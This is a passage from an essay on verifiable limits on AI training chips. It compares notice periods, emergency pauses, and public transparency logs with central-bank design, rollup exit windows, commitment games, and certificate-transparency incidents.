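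Romer and Romer find some support for this in the Federal Reserve. Its regional bank presidents, whom politicians appoint only indirectly, have tended to favor tighter policy than its governors, whom the US president appoints. But commercial banks help choose those banks' directors, which may explain part of the difference.

Trustees of this kind could choose the director of the safety agency that holds A's key. A's cabinet would then be unlikely to get a more compliant director before the next election. This would protect B from leaders who wanted a larger run mainly to win votes. It would protect B less from leaders who wanted a lasting lead for their country, because they might be content for their successors to get the credit.

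The trustees delay a change in who makes decisions, but not the decisions. The central bank can still change interest rates the same day, and Romer and Romer would let a supermajority of trustees dismiss an incompetent official early. A's chips could similarly require two years' notice to replace a key holder but only six months to raise the limit. B would then have two years' warning if A tried to fill the list of key holders with its own agencies.

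### Exit windows for software users

Rollups may be the software closest to A's chips in this respect. A rollup processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and records the results on it. Programs on Ethereum hold users' deposits, and the rollup's operators can usually replace these programs. An exit window gives users time to withdraw their money before an unwanted update takes effect.

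L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* grades rollups by how little users have to trust their operators. Stage 1 requires an exit window of at least seven days, but a security council can update the software immediately if 75 percent of its members agree. Stage 2 requires at least 30 days, even for updates that users have voted for. At that stage, the council may act only on errors that the blockchain itself can detect, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other.

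In 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* shortened a different delay from seven days to five. This delay is the minimum time that some Stage 1 rollups must allow for someone to prove that a reported result is false. L2BEAT estimated that defenders would need one day to outbid an attacker who was paying to keep their proof off the blockchain, and up to four days to overcome network failures. Stage 2 still requires seven days because it also accounts for an attack by a majority of the computers that run Ethereum. A and B could likewise set a notice period by first estimating how long B would need to respond.

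Users also need a way to exit that the operators can't block. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) describes a design in which users who see an update coming can force their transactions through before the deadline, even if the new rules would ban those transactions. Similarly, B's response should not depend on A's signature. But while a rollup user is safe after withdrawing their money, B has no comparable way to escape the consequences of A's larger run.

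Most rollups offer no such warning. In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) examined data on 129 projects from July 2025 and found that 111 (86 percent) could change their software instantly, with no exit window. Few of the 32 incidents they collected from 2022 to 2025 reflected this danger, and 19 were outages or similar disruptions. They still consider instant updates a serious risk because a malicious one could do great harm. The scarcity of such incidents suggests that operators usually have reasons to behave well, but it is weak evidence of what A would do if a single run could give it a lasting lead.

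### Emergencies

A notice period also delays changes that everyone needs. If a repair to the operation counter requires 30 days' notice, A can study the published repair to find the flaw and exploit it until the repair takes effect.

Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, proposes much faster updates, with authorities able to change the rules perhaps every ten minutes so that they can respond to an AI catastrophe. Chips can ignore a new rule until their licences expire, so a ten-minute response would need licences that lasted about ten minutes. A one-way link could deliver them without letting any data out, but the chips would stop if the link failed for longer than a licence lasts.

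If the same emergency procedure can also raise A's limit, the critics' original objection still applies in full, because six months' notice does not protect B from a group of key holders who can skip it. The Oasis key holders skipped their own delay by switching it off before they took back the stolen cryptocurrency. For the same reason, an update that shortens the notice period should have to wait for the full original period.

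One solution is to require B's signature for emergency increases only. A could raise the limit within minutes if B agreed, or after six months' notice if B didn't. A couldn't surprise B and wouldn't have to give B a permanent veto. If A needed a larger model to repair critical software that both countries used, B would have a good reason to sign. B might demand something in return. A could refuse and wait out the notice period, but in some emergencies six months would be far too long.

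L2BEAT's Stage 2 instead lets the security council skip the delay only when software can verify the problem. A's chips might likewise skip the delay if someone gave them a short calculation that their operation counter miscounted. But they couldn't verify an emergency outside the data center, such as a cyberattack or a war, so someone would have to decide whether it justified a larger run.

### A bypass that can only tighten the rules

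The key holders could instead have an emergency power to lower A's limit or pause its chips, while any increase still required six months' notice. This keeps the promise to B that nobody will suddenly loosen the limit, but gives up the promise to the chips' owner that nobody will suddenly tighten the rules or abuse them. A company in A could lose use of its data center within ten minutes, perhaps because the key holders misread the evidence or wanted to slow down a competitor.

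Dalrymple would require the authorities to disclose their policies, so that they had no secret way to shut down an owner's chips. This would help the owner challenge an abusive rule afterwards, but the authorities could still publish a rule and enforce it ten minutes later. The permanent limits Dalrymple wanted on later rules might also exempt some uses, such as hospitals' AI systems, from any emergency pause.

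A time limit on each pause would also reduce the danger. L2BEAT's *Stages update* lets people outside a rollup's security council pause it in an emergency, but the pause must expire, and the same group must then wait before ordering another. Without these conditions, someone could order a pause and bribe a few council members to keep it in place. On a council of eight where any decision takes six votes, three members could stop the others from lifting the pause.

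If A's chips could be paused for seven days, followed by a 30-day wait before the next pause, work would stop for at most seven days in every 37. But if five key holders could each order such pauses separately, they could take turns and stop the chips for 35 days in every 37. So after any pause, all five should have to wait 30 days before any of them can order another. When a pause expires, the chips should return to the previous limit, so that nobody can use an emergency to raise it.

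A pause could also protect B while the key holders repaired a flaw. They could stop large training runs immediately and use the seven days to check the repair before installing it. If they needed longer, they would have to either let A resume work with the flaw still in place or extend the pause without A's consent.

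## What a public log of updates achieves

A transparency log is a public record to which its operator can only add entries, because anyone who checks it can detect a deletion or alteration. Such a log could give A's chips the proof of publication they need before they start counting a notice period. Some defenders of update channels think a log would help even without a delay, since A may hesitate to raise its limit if B is sure to find out.

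### How a log proves what it contains

The log uses hashes, the same short fingerprints that key holders sign when they approve firmware. Suppose the log for A's chips has four entries, one for each firmware version from 5 to 8. The operator hashes each entry to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. Hashing h12 and h34 together gives the root, which the operator signs along with the number of entries. This structure is called a hash tree. Changing one digit in any of the four versions would change the root.

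Suppose B wants to check that version 7, the third entry, is in the log. B hashes its own copy of version 7 to get h3, and the operator sends B h4 and h12. B combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the signed root. If the two match, version 7 is in the log. The hashes the operator sends are called a proof of inclusion, and the proof stays short as the log grows. For a log with a million entries, it contains only about 20 hashes, so a chip could easily check it without help.

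B also wants to know that nobody has rewritten the earlier entries. Suppose B saved the root when the log had only three entries. That root combined h12 with h3, because the third entry had no partner yet. To prove that the four-entry log extends the old one, the operator sends B a consistency proof, which consists of h12, h3 and h4. B combines h12 with h3 and gets the old root. B then combines h3 with h4, combines the result with h12, and gets the new root. If the operator had altered version 6 in the meantime, h12 would have changed, and no single value of h12 would give B both roots.

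### Showing everyone the same log

These proofs don't stop the operator from keeping two logs. It could show B a log whose fourth entry is a harmless repair and show A's chips another whose fourth entry raises the limit to 10^27 FLOP. Each log would pass every check on its own. B could discover the trick only by comparing roots with someone who had seen the other log.

The usual remedy is independent witnesses. Each witness keeps the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after checking a proof that the two are consistent. An honest witness that has signed the log containing the harmless repair will therefore refuse to sign the other log. The chips ignore any root that too few witnesses have signed.

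If the chips require signatures from three of five witnesses, two conflicting roots need six signatures, so at least one witness must sign both. A might manage this with a single corrupt witness if A could show one log to two of the other witnesses and a different log to the remaining two. If the chips require four signatures, at least three witnesses must sign both roots, but any two witnesses, instead of three, could then block an update by refusing to sign.

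B would like every update to require its signature, since nobody could then hide an update from it. But B could then block any update by declining to sign as a witness, which amounts to the veto that A refused to give it. A might still accept B as one witness among several.

### Refusing updates that are not in the log

The simplest log records updates after the key holders have released them, so A could install an update and log it a month later, or never. In a stricter design, the chip rejects any update that arrives without a proof of inclusion in the log and a log root signed by enough witnesses. A then has to publish the update before its chips will run it.

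Apple uses a version of this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server attests to the software it is running, and the phone encrypts a request only for servers whose software matches a release in a public log. If Apple gave a server new software that secretly copied people's requests, it would have to log that software before phones would send the server anything, and researchers could then look for the copying.

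In Apple's system, the phone refuses to send data to a server running unlogged software, which works because the server is useless without that data. A's chips can train a model without anything from B, so the chips themselves would have to refuse unlogged updates.

Apple also writes the phone software that makes the check. In June 2026, it extended the service to Google's data centers and Nvidia's chips. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published by Apple, states that Apple devices will still trust only software Apple has approved. The log makes Apple's changes visible, but Apple doesn't need anyone else's agreement to make them. A would be in much the same position if it held the only update key for chips that checked a log.

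The extension also added an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. A similar register of A's chips, started at the factory, would help B notice if some had stopped sending attestations, but would not help B find out why.

### Proving that there is no secret update

B's greatest worry is an update that A has signed and not disclosed. As Petrie and Aarne point out, it is easy to prove that A signed an update but hard to prove that it didn't. An update's absence from the log doesn't prove that A never signed it, because A may not have logged it.

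Chips that reject unlogged updates largely avoid this problem. A can still sign secret updates, but its chips won't run them. B then only needs to know that the chips check that updates are logged, which the chips can confirm by attesting to firmware that includes this check.

The weak point is an update that removes the check. A would have to log that update, but might never have to log another. B should take such an update as seriously as one that removes the limit itself, and A's chips should apply the full notice period to it.

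If the chips don't check the log, B could instead compare the log with the count kept by a guarantee processor that holds A's key and numbers everything it signs. If the processor attests that it has signed nine updates and the log contains only eight, B knows one is missing. B would probably want its engineers to be present when the processor generated the key to make sure A kept no other copy.

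### Whether a rival will believe an alarm

Even a small doubt about what B sees could in theory ruin A's commitment. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) studnies games in which one player benefits by committing to an action before the other moves. Its basic finding is that this advantage disappears if the second player observes the first player's choice with even slight noise.

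The payoffs below show how this can happen, though they are not Bagwell's. A can keep its limit or raise it, and B can keep its training runs small or join a race.

| | B keeps its runs small | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | A gets 5, B gets 3 | A gets 3, B gets 2 |
| A raises the limit | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 1 |

If B can see perfectly what A has done, B races only if A raises the limit. A therefore gets 5 by keeping the limit and 4 by raising it, so it keeps the limit.

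Now suppose B's information is wrong 1 percent of the time. If B is certain that A will keep the limit, it will dismiss any report of a breach as a false alarm and keep its own runs small. A can then raise the limit and get 6. So B can't be certain that A will keep the limit, and the only stable outcome in which neither side acts at random is that A raises the limit and B races whatever the report says. A then gets 4 and loses the benefit of committing.

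Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. They showed that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which the players randomize, and that its outcome is close to that of full commitment when the noise is small. In the example, A keeps the limit 99 percent of the time, and B races after about 51 percent of the alarms. B has some reason to take an alarm seriously because A occasionally cheats. A gets 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation.

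It is less clear which equilibrium real players would reach. Schlag (2001) tested many models of how players learn or evolve and found that almost all allow the outcome in which the advantage is lost. But *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory test, with four levels of signal quality, that found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the second player pay for a more precise signal and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. B could similarly pay engineers to study A's updates.

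I think a log helps mainly by preventing false alarms. Bagwell's argument depends on B being able to dismiss a report of a breach as an error. If the log contains an update with A's valid signature that raises the limit from 10^26 to 10^27, B can't reasonably attribute it to a faulty measurement. B may still overlook some breaches, but in the example, if B races after every alarm and no alarm is false, A gains by raising the limit only if B misses more than half of all breaches.

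An update that changes a thousand lines of code is less clear evidence. If A insisted it was only a repair, B would again be unsure whether the alarm was real.

### A laboratory test of disclosure

Even if B can see exactly what A does, A may not behave any better. Duffy and Heinemann (2018) tested this in *Central Bank Reputation, Cheap Talk and Transparency as Substitutes for Commitment*, in which 480 students in Berlin and Pittsburgh played a repeated Barro–Gordon inflation game.

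The students played in groups of five, with one as the central banker and four as forecasters. To keep their opinions about economics from affecting play, the instructions described two containers of water instead of unemployment and inflation. In the basic version, the forecasters first guessed how much water would end up in the second container, which stood for inflation. The central banker saw their average guess and then moved between 0 and 80 units into that container. A random flow added up to 40 more. Forecasters earned more for accurate guesses. The central banker earned more for keeping both containers near their targets, and could reduce "unemployment" by creating more inflation than the forecasters expected.

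After each round, the game continued with a probability of five in six, so games lasted six rounds on average. When a game ended, the computer formed new groups and chose new central bankers.

Duffy and Heinemann compared six versions of the game. In the full-commitment version, the central banker had to choose first and couldn't change the decision. In the other five, the central banker chose after seeing the forecasts. Some of these added a nonbinding announcement before the forecasts, disclosure of the central banker's exact choice after each round, or both. In the last version, everyone learned about that round's shock to unemployment before the forecasts. The table gives the central bankers' results as a percentage of what the best policy would have achieved.

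| Version | All rounds | First 15 rounds | Last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 89.8 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Free choice | 63.9 | 65.1 | 63.7 |
| Free choice with announcement | 82.1 | 90.9 | 72.8 |
| Free choice with disclosure | 65.2 | 70.3 | 60.6 |
| Free choice with announcement and disclosure | 66.0 | 71.3 | 62.9 |
| Free choice with the shock known to all | 66.8 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

(The version with both announcement and disclosure had fewer rounds, so its last two figures cover the first and last 12.)

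Reputation alone was a poor substitute for commitment, and disclosure made no significant difference to how much inflation the central bankers chose. In theory, reputation could have worked as well as the best policy, with or without disclosure. According to the model, good behavior is sustainable without disclosure if a central banker values the next round at least 80 percent as much as the current one. With disclosure, the threshold falls to 25 percent, because forecasters can tell a central banker who cheated from one who was unlucky with the random flow. The students' game set the value of the next round at about 83 percent of the current one, which is above both thresholds.

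The table measures the central banker's results, on which announcements look much more successful, but B is in the position of a forecaster. Central bankers promised lower inflation than they delivered, and forecasters partly believed them. With announcements, forecasters earned 3,426 points a round, the lowest average of the six versions, compared with 3,799 under commitment. The effect of announcements also faded as forecasters learned to distrust them.

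When the central bankers' choices were also public, forecasters gave the announcements less than half as much weight. Publishing the choices seems to have made the forecasters more skeptical without making the central bankers more honest.

An earlier experiment by Arifovic and Sargent had a more encouraging result. Duffy and Heinemann report that in about three quarters of its sessions, policymakers without any commitment eventually learned the best policy and kept to it for some time, though some later slid back. The results may differ because those policymakers couldn't see the forecasts before they acted, so they couldn't deliberately surprise anyone. A, by contrast, would probably know a good deal about B's preparations.

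Duffy and Heinemann expect the comparisons between versions to hold outside the laboratory, even if the exact numbers don't. They should be applied to states with care, because states differ from the students in important ways. A student central banker soon moved to an anonymous new group and left any bad reputation behind, while A and B will face each other for decades. The forecasters could respond to cheating only by expecting more inflation, but B could impose sanctions or start its own large run. These differences suggest that disclosure would work better between states. However, it might work less well if a state could win a lasting lead with a single surprise, which no student could do.

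The experiment also tested only disclosure after the event. It is evidence against relying on a log that merely records what A has done, but we can't infer much from it about a log combined with a notice period.

### Certificates that nobody noticed

The largest test of public logs so far involves website certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the real website. Organizations called certification authorities sign these certificates, and a browser trusts every authority on its list. In 2011, hackers used the keys of a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, to issue hundreds of false certificates. The attack led to certificate transparency, a system of public logs where website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

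Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed statements from at least two logs. Such a statement can be a promise to add the certificate soon, and Apple allows the logs it accepts up to 24 hours to do so. A's chips could avoid accepting an update before it is logged by requiring proof that the log already contains it.

The logs can work as designed without anyone noticing what is in them. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites for millions of devices. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. An attacker with one of them who could intercept a user's traffic might have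 impersonated the service to devices that trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Android and Apple's systems did not.

All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but apparently nobody reported them until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Fina said that it had issued them for internal testing and mistyped the address, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

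Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it operates certificate logs and runs a service that warns customers about suspicious certificates. But that service didn't send alerts for certificates issued for IP addresses. Cloudflare also had too many legitimate certificates for its staff to review by hand, and it hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domains because they were so noisy. Outsiders reported the problem through its vulnerability program on September 2 and 3, but staff misjudged both reports.

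A message to a public mailing list (Zhang, 2025, *Incident Report*) finally got Cloudflare's attention. It identified three certificates that were still valid. Cloudflare replied within 35 minutes, Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning. Once people were looking, they soon found other suspicious certificates from Fina, including one for an address that belonged to Oracle.

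Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be in a log, so they would have accepted the twelve certificates even if Fina had never logged them.

A log for A's chips would have far fewer entries, and B would have a strong reason to read every one. But B would also have to understand them, and while anyone can search a certificate for the address 1.1.1.1, a few altered lines in a large firmware update may take weeks to analyze. B would also need to get the code in time to analyze it. Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so for a while outsiders may know that a new version exists without being able to inspect it. B would therefore want A to publish the complete source code before the notice period began.

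Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes free tools that let researchers check the log's consistency and run each release on their own computers. Apple also offers up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws. A reward might attract independent experts to check A's updates too, but B couldn't count on them to finish in time.

Finally, someone has to be able to penalize A for a bad update. Microsoft could block Fina's certificates within hours because it controls which ones Windows accepts, but B has no such control over A's chips unless it holds a key. Without one, B depends on sanctions, its own training runs or other states' disapproval. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge publicly, and its critics could not stop it.
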